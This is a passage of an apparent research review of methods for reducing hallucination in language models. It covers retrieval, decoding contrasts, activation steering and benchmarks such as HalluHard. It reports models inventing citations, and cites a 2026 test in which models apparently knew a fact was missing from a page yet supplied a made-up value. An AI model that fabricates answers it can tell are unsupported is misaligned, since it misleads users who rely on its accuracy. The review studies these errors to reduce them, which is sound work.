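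Lamba and colleagues don't follow the rule closely in their placements. They list retrieval as mitigation, although it normally happens before the model writes. They list fine-tuning on fact-checked data as mitigation under one name and as prevention under another. They also put knowledge editing under training, while Huang and colleagues put it under data. Lamba and colleagues accept that categories can overlap and that some placements need judgement, but two teams using the same three stages should probably agree on a method as well known as knowledge editing.

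The stage a remedy is listed under also doesn't always show whether a user can apply it. Both surveys list retrieval as a remedy for data problems, but it doesn't require access to the training data, since anyone who can paste a document into a prompt can supply outside information. The other remedies for data problems usually require training a model or changing its weights.

### Dividing by retrieval or reasoning

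*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides the methods into four groups. Prompt-based methods word the request more carefully, retrieval-based methods supply evidence, and reasoning-based methods make the model work in steps or check its steps. The fourth group, "model-centric training and adaptation", covers fine-tuning, training on another model's outputs, self-learning and decoding.

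Separating retrieval from reasoning is useful for questions that take several steps. Suppose a user asks which university the discoverer of penicillin attended. A model that hasn't learned where Alexander Fleming studied needs a document with that information, but one that has learned both facts and fails to connect them may only need to write out the intermediate step.

In practice, many methods combine external and internal remedies. Alansari and Luqman's reasoning group includes chain-of-question prompting, which splits a question into parts and requires at least one retrieved source for each step. It also includes Chain-of-Verification, in which the model can rely entirely on its own memory. A division by source of information would put these two methods on opposite sides. The fourth group, "training and adaptation", includes DoLa, a decoding method that compares predictions from a model's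 earlier and later layers, although Alansari and Luqman point out that DoLa needs neither fine-tuning nor retrieval. A developer who skipped this group for lack of a training budget would therefore miss a method they could use.

### Dividing by the object changed

Huang's 2026 review classifies methods by what they change in the process of producing an answer. The table below gives one example from each of its five families and, in the last column, the number of works in each. The other 26 of the 116 works are surveys, benchmarks and background studies.

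| Family | Example | Access the example needs | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input evidence | FreshPrompt puts search results in the prompt | Text | 11 |
| Token scores | Context-aware decoding compares predictions with and without a document | Token scores | 23 |
| Internal states | SEA edits activations, using patterns estimated from examples | Activations | 48 |
| Claim revision | RARR searches for evidence about a draft and revises it | Text | 5 |
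| Answer policy | Conformal abstention compares several sampled answers before deciding whether to answer | Text | 3 |

The count for internal states is large because the review emphasizes steering, as Huang points out, so it isn't a measure of the whole field.

Huang groups methods into families by where they make the correction. Some methods switch off attention heads only to produce a second, worse prediction, then choose the token by comparing the two predictions. Huang puts these under token scores. Methods that alter the heads during ordinary generation belong under internal states. A system that retrieves a passage and later checks its draft against that passage belongs to two families.

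A separate scale describes how much preparation a method needs:

- T0: use existing components as they are.
- T1: estimate statistics, a threshold or a direction from example data.
- T2: train an additional part, such as a probe or a retriever.
- T3: change the weights of the model itself.

The review concentrates on T0 and T1. Of its 44 core studies, 32 need no preparation (T0) and 12 need example data (T1). All seven core studies of input evidence are at T0, compared with 10 of the 16 on internal states. DoLa is at T1 because its developers used validation data to select which layers to compare. Inference-Time Intervention is at T2 because its developers trained probes to find which attention heads to change. An internal method can therefore take considerable work to reproduce even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

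This division is probably the most practical one for choosing a method. A company that can only exchange text with a commercial model can add documents, revise drafts or compare repeated answers, but it can't edit activations. A team running an open model on its own computers can try all five families, and the preparation scale roughly indicates the work involved.

Methods in the same family can still get their information from different sources. RARR and Chain-of-Verification both revise a draft, need only text and are at T0, but RARR searches for evidence, while Chain-of-Verification asks the same model again. If the model has never learned Adam Kalai's birthday, only RARR has a chance of finding it.

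Huang's scheme includes abstention, which the external–internal division tends to leave out. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) also treats abstention as separate from editing, fine-tuning and decoding. If methods are classified by source and place, a safeguard that runs a question twice and abstains if the answers differ belongs with self-checking. But its aim is different, because it withholds a doubtful answer without trying to correct it.

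### What the model can see, and what it uses

Liu and colleagues relate the remedies to the parts of their definition of hallucination. Retrieval and fuller descriptions of the web page an agent is working on change the view, which is the part of the reference world available to the model. Better training or a better architecture improves the model's internal picture of the world. They put outside verifiers, calibration and training to abstain in another group, which acts on the truth function or on the model's incentives.

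The view closely matches the retrieval cell of the two-by-two table. Knowledge editing would presumably count as an improvement to the internal picture, so this scheme separates it from retrieval even though both add facts. The account of verifiers is less convincing. The truth function determines whether a claim is true, and a verifier can only estimate the result and stop some false claims from reaching the user.

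Steering and context-aware decoding do not fit clearly into any of these groups. If the institute's staff list is already in the prompt, making the model give more weight to it changes how the model uses its input, without changing the input or requiring new training. "Internal intervention" is a useful label for this kind of change, though its boundaries are unclear.

Huang suggests a way to tell whether retrieval or the model is at fault when a system retrieves documents and still answers wrongly. Researchers can put a verified passage directly into the prompt, which rules out a search failure. If the model now answers correctly, the system needs better retrieval. If it still answers wrongly, another search is unlikely to help.

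## How well does supplying external knowledge work?

With access to outside documents, models can nearly solve some tests of factual recall. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves little room for improvement. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *HALLUHARD* as a reason for building a harder test. On their benchmark, search halved the error rate of one leading model and cut that of another by less than a third. Even with search, both models made errors in 30% to 40% of cases.

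A document has to pass through several steps before it can affect an answer, and things can go wrong at each of them.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks who the institute's director is, this time without attaching the old annual report. A typical system with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) would work as follows:

1. Form a query. The model or other software turns the question into a search query, such as "current director of the institute".
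2. Fetch passages. The software has already split a collection of documents into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It computes an embedding for the query too, and fetches the passages with the closest ones. Other systems match keywords or use a web search engine.
3. Rank them. A slower model often compares the query with each fetched passage and reorders the list.
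4. Place the best few in the context, next to the user's question.
5. Generate. The model predicts the answer one token at a time, as it always does.

The retrieved text makes some names more probable but adds no step that checks the answer. A highly ranked passage can also be out of date. The sentence "Ms A is the director of the institute" in the old report matches the question almost word for word, while a staff list that gives Ms B's title among forty others may match it less well.

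Lewis and colleagues, who introduced RAG in 2020, built the ranking into the model's probabilities. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the retriever gives the old report a weight of 0.6 and the staff list 0.4, and the model copies the name from either with a probability of 0.9. "Ms A" then gets a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and "Ms B" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The outdated name wins because the report's wording is closer to the question's, which has no bearing on who holds the post. Most current systems put all the passages into one context and let the model weigh them, so the weights are no longer visible, but the problem remains.

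### Searching during reasoning

One query is enough when the question contains all the necessary search terms. "Which university did the institute's director attend?" is harder, because the page about the director's education may not mention the institute. The system has to find the director's name first and then search for that person.

Huang describes several ways to do this. Self-Ask has the model write out the missing sub-question ("Who is the director?") and answer it before going on. ReAct lets the model call a search tool after any step of its reasoning. A third approach alternates between reasoning and retrieval, using the latest reasoning step to find the next passage.

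A mistake in an early step can carry through to the final answer. If the first search returns the old report, the next search will look up Ms A's education and may well find an accurate page about it. The final answer would then be wrong, even though every step after the first had a good source.

The system also has to determine when to search. In one design, the model drafts its next sentence, and if some of the tokens have low probability, the software runs a search and the model rewrites the sentence. In another, the software uses a complete draft as the query. Huang notes that a full draft contains more relationships for the search to match, but also more unsupported assumptions. Simhi and colleagues found that models are often certain of wrong answers, and a system that searches only when the model is unsure would not run a search in those cases.

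To compare such systems fairly, Huang recommends using the same document collection, scoring the evidence they find separately from their answers, and counting searches and model calls. A system that answers more questions correctly may have found a passage the others missed or made better use of the same passage, and an accuracy score alone doesn't show which.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as (institute, has director, Ms B), sometimes with dates. Software translates the question into a query for that link and adds the result to the model's context. This suits the director question well because the graph can record when Ms A's term ended, whereas an old report still names her as director.

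Someone still has to update the graph, and until they record Ms B's appointment, it is as out of date as the report. The software can also make mistakes when translating the question. If it confuses the institute with another of a similar name, it will return the director of the wrong institute. Short links leave out most of what documents contain, such as a court's reasons for a decision. Graphs are probably most useful for facts that fit a fixed form and that some organisation already keeps up to date.

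### Revising a draft against evidence

Retrieval can also come after the model has written its answer. RARR (Gao and colleagues, 2023) writes questions about a draft, searches for evidence on each one, checks whether the draft agrees with the evidence, and edits the parts that don't.

One comparison tested RARR against an earlier editor, EFEC, on statements written by a language model. It measured attribution, which is how far the retrieved evidence supports the text, and whether the edited text kept the original's intent. EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but EFEC kept the intent in only 16% of cases, against 90% for RARR. An editor can easily raise attribution by removing whatever it can't support, so a gain in attribution means little without a measure of whether the intent was kept. These systems date from before 2024, but the same check would apply to a current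 one.

Small edits can introduce new errors. Suppose the draft reads "Ms A, a physicist, has led the institute since 2015," but the staff list shows that Ms B is the head. If the editor changes only the name, the sentence will give Ms B Ms A's profession and start date. RARR's separate questions could catch this, but only if they cover each detail and the search finds evidence about Ms B.

### Well-documented facts

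The benefit of search depends a good deal on what people ask. The FActScore test asks a model for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and checks each claim. On this test, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). The rate fell by almost three quarters, though it was already low without browsing.

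Search may help most when a model recalls little. Google's FACTS benchmark has one test of recall and another in which models can search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8 from memory and 77.7 with search, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 and 73.2. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't directly measure the effect of search. Still, Opus was about 25 points behind GPT-5 on recall and less than 5 points behind when both could search.

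### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues wanted questions that stay hard even when a model can search. They assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half from papers with more than 1,000. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

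For the first three subjects, a judging system extracts claims that have citations, looks for each cited source and reads its full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time. For programming, the system checks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds one.

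To save money, the researchers used only 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming questions. The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models they tested both with and without search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
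| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both models a great deal on research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on programming, where their hallucination rates rose by 2 and 3 points respectively, though increases that small could easily be due to chance. The averages are a rough guide at best, because they combine rates measured per claim in three subjects with a rate measured per response in the fourth.

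These rates are far higher than those on FActScore. GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 3.7% there without browsing and 64.8% here without search. The questions here are harder, and the standard is stricter. A claim counts as a hallucination if it is true but has the wrong source, or if its source supports it only in part. In the legal questions, even a wrong year in the citation is enough. The 64.8% is therefore not the share of the model's claims that were false.

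The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from answers to research questions, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 92.5% agreement between the annotators. This agreement is high enough to trust the large drops in the table, but not differences of a few points.

### Real sources, unsupported claims

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references and unsupported content separately. With search, wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. They stress that search fixes references much better than content. This is true of the proportional reductions, but in percentage points unsupported content fell by at least as much for both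 models.

The two categories overlap, because a claim with a wrong reference usually fails the content test too. Subtracting the rate of wrong references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims where the reference was right but the source didn't support the claim.

| Research questions | Wrong reference | Right reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
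| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, the middle column barely changes. Search still improved the content somewhat, since more claims had a correct reference. Among those claims, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from about 74% to 24%.

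Opus may not be better at reading sources, though. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2-thinking may therefore have cited papers after seeing only a title and a summary. If so, adding a tool that opens PDFs would help more than switching to a better model.

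### Later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think the models build on their own earlier mistakes, and point out that between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model.

This is probably part of the explanation, but most wrong references were not repeated. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since the model playing the user was told to ask something specific, and specific questions about a paper or a ruling require details that are harder to get right. In programming, where follow-ups narrowed the task to something like fixing one function, the rate went down. One could separate the two explanations by correcting the model's first answer before asking the same follow-up questions.

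### Niche facts and invented ones

In a separate experiment to test when models abstain, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure things that exist and some about things they invented. For questions about art and research, they used the same templates for both kinds. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist.

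The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but too little to make it right. That fits the evidence that a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal. It also means that tests with invented names, like the Storyhouse bookstore in *HalluLens*, could overstate how cautious a model would be about an obscure real bookstore.

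Retrieving outside documents would help most with obscure facts, but these are also the facts for which a model may fail to detect that it needs retrieval. A system that always searches avoids this problem but runs many unnecessary searches.

### When the search finds nothing, or finds the wrong thing

If the collection contains no document about the institute's director, retrieval can't help, and the model has to rely on its memory. It should then usually say that the search found nothing, even though accuracy-based tests reward guessing.

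Stale passages are harder to notice because they look like an answer. FreshQA, a question set that Huang discusses, tests for this with facts that change over time. It also includes questions with a false premise. "Why did Ms B resign?" would be one if she were still in the post. A search may return pages about another resignation, and a model that accepts the premise can use them to write a convincing account of something that never happened.

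False passages can also outnumber true ones. Ten websites may name the wrong director because they all copied one article, so they count as only one source. Repeated answers from a model's own memory are not independent evidence either, because the model can return the same error each time it is queried.

Astute RAG, a 2025 method, is designed to weigh a model's memory against retrieved text. The model first generates text about the question from memory. The system adds this text to the retrieved passages and labels each item with its source. The model then groups the accounts that agree and resolves the conflicts between groups. In the director example, an old report naming Ms A would appear beside an account from memory naming Ms B, and the model could detect that the report is older.

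However, labeling one account as "memory" and another as "retrieved" makes little difference in itself. In an experiment that Huang reports, adding the labels to the same system raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA, for an overall gain of 0.6 points. The small gain is not surprising, because the labels don't indicate which account is right. A publication date would probably be more useful for a question about who holds a post today, but it wouldn't help with a passage that was wrong when it was written.

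### Passages that don't contain the answer

A search often returns passages on the right subject that leave out the fact the user wants. For example, an institute's website might describe its history, budget and building without naming its director. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2025) called a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question, and used a language model to sort examples by this standard.

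The larger models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even with sufficient context. Most worryingly, Gemma, an open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient context. The related text seems to have made it more likely to answer, even though it lacked the information to answer correctly.

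Joren and colleagues then combined the model's confidence with an estimate of whether the context was sufficient to decide when the system should abstain. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. This is a modest improvement for an extra check on every question, but it may be worthwhile where errors have serious consequences.

Newer models still have this problem, at least when nobody tells them what to do about missing information. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a September 2026 test by a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell services. The testers made 42 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contained a fact, such as the author's name, and the other left it out. Both contained a decoy, such as the name of the person who checked the article.

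When the fact was missing from the page, 16 models invented a value 70.7% of the time. Instructing them to return an empty value in such cases and not to guess reduced the rate to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 invented values out of 36 to 6, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 14 to 1. Each model had only one run, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the overall drop is too large to be chance.

The drop suggests that the models could usually tell that the fact was missing and supplied a value anyway because the task seemed to call for one, and that most of these errors did not come from misreading the text. The instruction also helped much more here than a similar one did when DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday. These models are newer, which may explain some of the difference. A more basic reason to expect it is that a model can check a page in its context for an author's name but has no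 comparable way to search its own weights for a date.

### Passages the model ignores or misreads

Even when the right passage is in the context, the model may not use it. Huang reports that moving a relevant passage to a different place in a long prompt changes how well models perform. The model may also rely on a conflicting fact in its memory instead of the passage, or use the passage but get a detail wrong.

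Swapping and moving passages can help find the cause of a failure. If researchers replace the good passage with a plausible false one and the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the passage. If the answer changes when they move the good passage without changing the rest of the prompt, its position is the problem. Huang recommends including the false passage in any test of a method that increases models' attention to their documents, because such a method could otherwise score well by making the model follow its documents even when they are false.

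Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models since 2023 by how closely they stick to the text they receive. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer version, in which a language model judges the answers using human-annotated examples. Such a ranking tests only the last step of RAG, because the models receive their text directly. A system built on a high-scoring model can still fail by retrieving the wrong documents.

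Another approach makes misreadings easier for a user to find. The model first selects the exact passages it will rely on, then writes each sentence from them and links back to them. Together, the citations should support the whole sentence, and each one should contribute to that support. The model can still make errors, but the user has to check a line or two instead of a forty-page judgment.

### Legal research tools

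Some vendors of legal research tools built on retrieval advertised that their products avoided or eliminated hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim by putting about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, without access to a legal database, did worse than any of them, so retrieval helped, but much less than the vendors claimed.

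Most of the ways retrieval can fail occur in law. A search can rank an overruled decision highly because its wording matches the query, as happened with the institute's old report. A ruling from the wrong jurisdiction may be accurate but not apply. A real case with a made-up holding is harder to catch than a case that doesn't exist, because a lawyer who looks up the citation will find a real case.

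Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. That improvement may explain the recent fall in new cases in Damien Charlotin's database. But the database mainly collects invented authorities, which search is good at preventing, and it would probably miss many real authorities that were misdescribed.

HalluHard gives more recent figures for the second kind of error, and about 200 of its 250 legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. With search, 33.0% of the legal claims Opus 4.5 cited a source for were hallucinations, as were 35.6% of those from GPT-5.2-thinking. These rates are similar to the worst of the earlier ones, but they are per claim, not per answer. If a third of claims failed independently of each other, an answer with five of them would contain at least one failure about 87% of the time. But HalluHard's judge is very strict, and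 the models were general assistants using web search, not products with a legal database, so the comparison can't show whether the commercial tools have improved. The results do give a lawyer who uses a general assistant good reason to read the cited case as well as confirm that it exists.

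## How well does intervening inside the model work?

Search can give a model the right document, but the model may still answer from outdated memory or misstate a fact stored in its weights. Internal interventions target these failures by changing token scores or activations. They can greatly change the answers of small open models, but it is less clear that they make those answers more truthful. Some well-known gains came from models answering more often, or from tests that reward models for following a false passage.

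### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding changes the scores of candidate tokens just before the program picks one. The model makes two predictions for the next token, and the method favours tokens that the preferred prediction rates higher than the reference prediction does. Huang gives a general formula for the score of a token w:

s(w) = a·log p₊(w) − b·log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the token's probability in the preferred prediction, p₋ is its probability in the reference, and a and b set how much each counts. Exponentiating removes the logarithms and gives each token a weight of p₊ᵃ / p₋ᵇ.

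*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, in which the preferred prediction is made with the supplied passage and the reference prediction without it. Suppose a user attaches the institute's current staff list, which names Ms B as director, and asks who the director is. The model's memory strongly favours Ms A. The table illustrates this case with invented probabilities, setting a = 2 and b = 1.

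| Name | Probability with the list | Probability without it | Weight | Share between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms B (new) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20 | 91% |
| Ms A (old) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.31 | 9% |

Greedy decoding would have picked Ms A, who is still slightly more probable than Ms B when the list is in the input. But the list raised Ms B's probability eightfold and lowered Ms A's, and the contrast amplifies that shift enough to clearly favor Ms B.

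The formula needs a safeguard against unlikely tokens. If an odd token had a probability of 0.1% with the list and one in ten million without it, its weight would be 10, more than that of either name. Many contrastive methods therefore consider only tokens that are already plausible under the preferred prediction.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on several families of models from before 2024. It raised LLaMA's factuality scores on summaries by 14.3%, and it worked especially well when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. The method requires no further training, but the model has to make two predictions for every token.

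### When the passage is wrong

Now suppose the user attaches the old annual report, which names Ms A, but the model has learned the correct answer, Ms B. With the report, the model gives Ms A a probability of 0.40 and Ms B 0.50. Without it, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.80. The same arithmetic as before now gives Ms A 91% of the weight. Ordinary greedy decoding would have chosen the correct name, but context-aware decoding chooses the outdated one.

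The answer is now more faithful to the report but less factual, so the change helps only a user who wants to know whom the report names.

A passage that omits the answer can also cause errors. Suppose a web page mentions the institute's founder but no director. The page raises the founder's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, while "I don't know" stays at 0.50. The founder's weight is 0.10² / 0.01 = 1, and the weight of "I don't know" is 0.50² / 0.50 = 0.5. The contrast therefore ranks the founder above "I don't know", although the model assigned "I don't know" five times the founder's probability. Huang recommends testing such methods on correct passages, misleading ones and ones that omit the answer, and these two examples show why testing on correct passages alone isn't enough.

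Later methods try to limit the damage. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to keep the contrast from making outputs worse. Contrastive decoding with abstention, a 2025 method that Huang describes, adds the prediction the model makes when prompted to abstain. If the method gives memory and the passage a weight of 0.1 each, the abstaining prediction gets the remaining 0.8. But the weights depend on the model's confidence, so a false memory the model is confident in would still get a high weight.

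### Comparing layers

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues developed in 2023, doesn't need a source passage. It compares the model's final prediction with a prediction from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has grown from the earlier layer to the final one. The idea is that later layers add factual knowledge, while earlier ones reflect more general patterns in language.

For example, suppose a model is asked to name Australia's capital. An earlier layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.30 and Canberra 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. With a = b = 1, Sydney's weight is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 and Canberra's is 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. Canberra gets about 73% of their combined weight, even though Sydney had the higher probability in the final layer.

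But a wrong answer can also become more probable across the layers. If the model has learned a popular myth well, we would expect the myth to gain probability in the later layers just as a fact does.

DoLa's best-known result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each answer from LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model, was scored for truth and informativeness, and a reply such as "I have no comment" counted as true but not informative. With DoLa, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. True but uninformative answers therefore fell from 30.8% to 7.3%. The model gave more informative answers, but also more false ones, so the higher combined score does not show a reduction in hallucination.

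| Answers on TruthfulQA | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

DoLa mainly made the model stop giving empty answers. Mostly it gave useful true answers instead, but false answers also rose by about 6 points. A user who values information might accept that tradeoff, but DoLa made this model's hallucination worse.

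### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the calculation earlier, before the model has produced token scores. The basic version has four steps:

1. Collect questions, each with a true answer and a false one.
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for the true answers, average those for the false answers, and subtract the second from the first. The result is a direction, d.
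4. While the model answers a new question, replace its activations h at that layer with h + αd.

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses it. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 2) for false ones, then d = (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5).

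The subtraction captures every average difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to truth. If the true answers in the examples are also more cautious, d will push the model towards caution as well. On a test that counts cautious answers as true, this added caution could look like better knowledge.

Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues, changes the activations of only a small number of attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the heads whose probes were most accurate. For each selected head, they estimated a direction and scaled it by how much the head's activations normally vary along it. They added the scaled direction to the head's activations each time the model generated a token.

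On TruthfulQA, this raised LLaMA-7B's joint score for truth and informativeness from 30.5 to 42.3. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising the cross-entropy loss from 2.16 to 2.41. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the actual next token fell by about 22%, a substantial drop for a change that is supposed to affect only truthfulness.

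Where the direction is added matters a good deal. In their 2024 work on matching remedies to a model's knowledge, Simhi and colleagues compared several places in Llama 2 7B. Changing the output of the attention components worked well, but changing the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every component adds to, harmed the model's general ability to predict text. Directions also worked better when they were estimated from activations recorded before the answer rather than after it, probably because the intervention has to act before the answer.

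They also found that a common shortcut for measuring success is unreliable. Many researchers check only whether steering makes a model rate the right answer above a wrong one, but a model that does this can still write something else.

### Fixed and state-dependent edits

Adding αd shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that were already leading to a correct answer. Some newer methods make the change depend on the current activation.

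One way to edit an activation h is to remove its projection onto a chosen direction, which is the part of h that lies along that direction. If u is a direction of length 1 associated with false answers, h·u measures how far h extends along u, and the edit h − (h·u)u removes that part. An activation that extends 3 units along u loses all 3, while one that doesn't extend along u stays the same. Adding a fixed vector would move both by the same amount.

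The word "projection" can be misleading because some methods project only the steering vector. They filter out parts of it that seem to reflect topic or style, then add what remains to every activation. Huang points out that this still shifts every activation by the same vector, however many dimensions the filter has.

Other methods first check whether a change is needed. The dynamic version by Simhi and colleagues intervenes in a component only when a reliable probe on that component predicts a hallucination, which reduced the harm from editing the residual stream. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) computes a confidence score from the activations at a middle layer and shifts those activations in the direction that raises the score. This could help when low confidence precedes a mistake, but it seems unlikely to help with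 the confident errors on known facts found in other experiments, and it might strengthen them.

### Can one edit improve both truth and faithfulness?

A method that improves a model's factuality can harm its faithfulness, and vice versa. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with SPACE, which they describe in *Two Birds with One Stone*. They trained probes on a factuality dataset and a faithfulness dataset, and kept only the attention heads that ranked highly on both. They then clustered the activations, estimated a direction towards the region where the factual and faithful clusters overlapped, and added that direction to the activations at those heads.

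The factuality dataset was TruthfulQA, and the faithfulness dataset was PDTB, a collection of texts with questions about how the events in them relate to each other. The table gives the overall score on each dataset for two of the models, and higher is better.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B Chat, PDTB | Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2 7B, PDTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 17.4 | 54.8 | 26.5 |
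| Context-aware decoding | 54.2 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 33.2 |
| DoLa | 59.2 | 15.9 | 61.3 | 15.0 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 59.9 | 14.8 | 56.2 | 17.3 |
| SPACE | 67.1 | 26.1 | 75.8 | 44.6 |

The three older methods each improve one score and lower the other, while SPACE improves both by a wide margin. The gains from Inference-Time Intervention are much smaller here than the nearly 12 points originally reported for LLaMA-7B, which suggests that a method tuned on one model may work less well on another.

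SPACE's lead may be smaller than reported. Wang and colleagues used 20% of the data to build the method and tested it on the rest of the same datasets, so the results don't show whether it works on other subjects. They took some of the scores for rival methods from earlier publications and produced others themselves. On a third model, one of DoLa's multiple-choice scores fell from 55.7 to 7.5, so low that something may have gone wrong in the comparison. TruthfulQA provides no passages, so it's unclear what context-aware decoding was contrasting there.

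SPACE produced smaller gains on three more models, raising the TruthfulQA score by between 3 and 7.3 points and the PDTB score by a little over 2. These tests used the same two datasets as before. PDTB is also a narrow test of faithfulness, since a model could understand how events relate and still add unsupported claims to a summary.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that factual and faithful activations must overlap. The proof is circular because it assumes that any blend of a factual activation and a faithful one is both factual and faithful. Since a blend can give all the weight to one activation, this assumption would also make the two sets identical, leaving no trade-off to solve. The case for an overlap therefore depends on the experiments.

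### A dial between memory and passage

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a direction that controls which source a model follows. They asked each question alone ("What is the capital of France?") and again after a false statement ("The capital of France is Lyon"). To estimate the direction, they used questions that the model answered correctly when asked alone but incorrectly after the false statement. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, then subtracted the average for prompts with the false statement from the average for prompts without it.

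Adding this direction makes the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it makes the model rely more on the passage. The researchers make this change in one layer, at the last token of the prompt. They choose the layer where the two groups of activations differ most in direction.

Steering works in both directions, towards the model's memory or towards the passage it is given, on all four main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. On NQ-Swap questions, which come with altered passages, steering towards memory raised the share of remembered answers from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 46.5% to 54.6% in Qwen3 8B.

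To test transfer, they applied the direction and strength chosen on NQ-Swap to other datasets. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Answers from memory, unsteered | Steered towards memory | Answers from the passage or prompt, unsteered | Steered towards the passage or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 34.1% |
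| MemoTrap | 66.7% | 75.4% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
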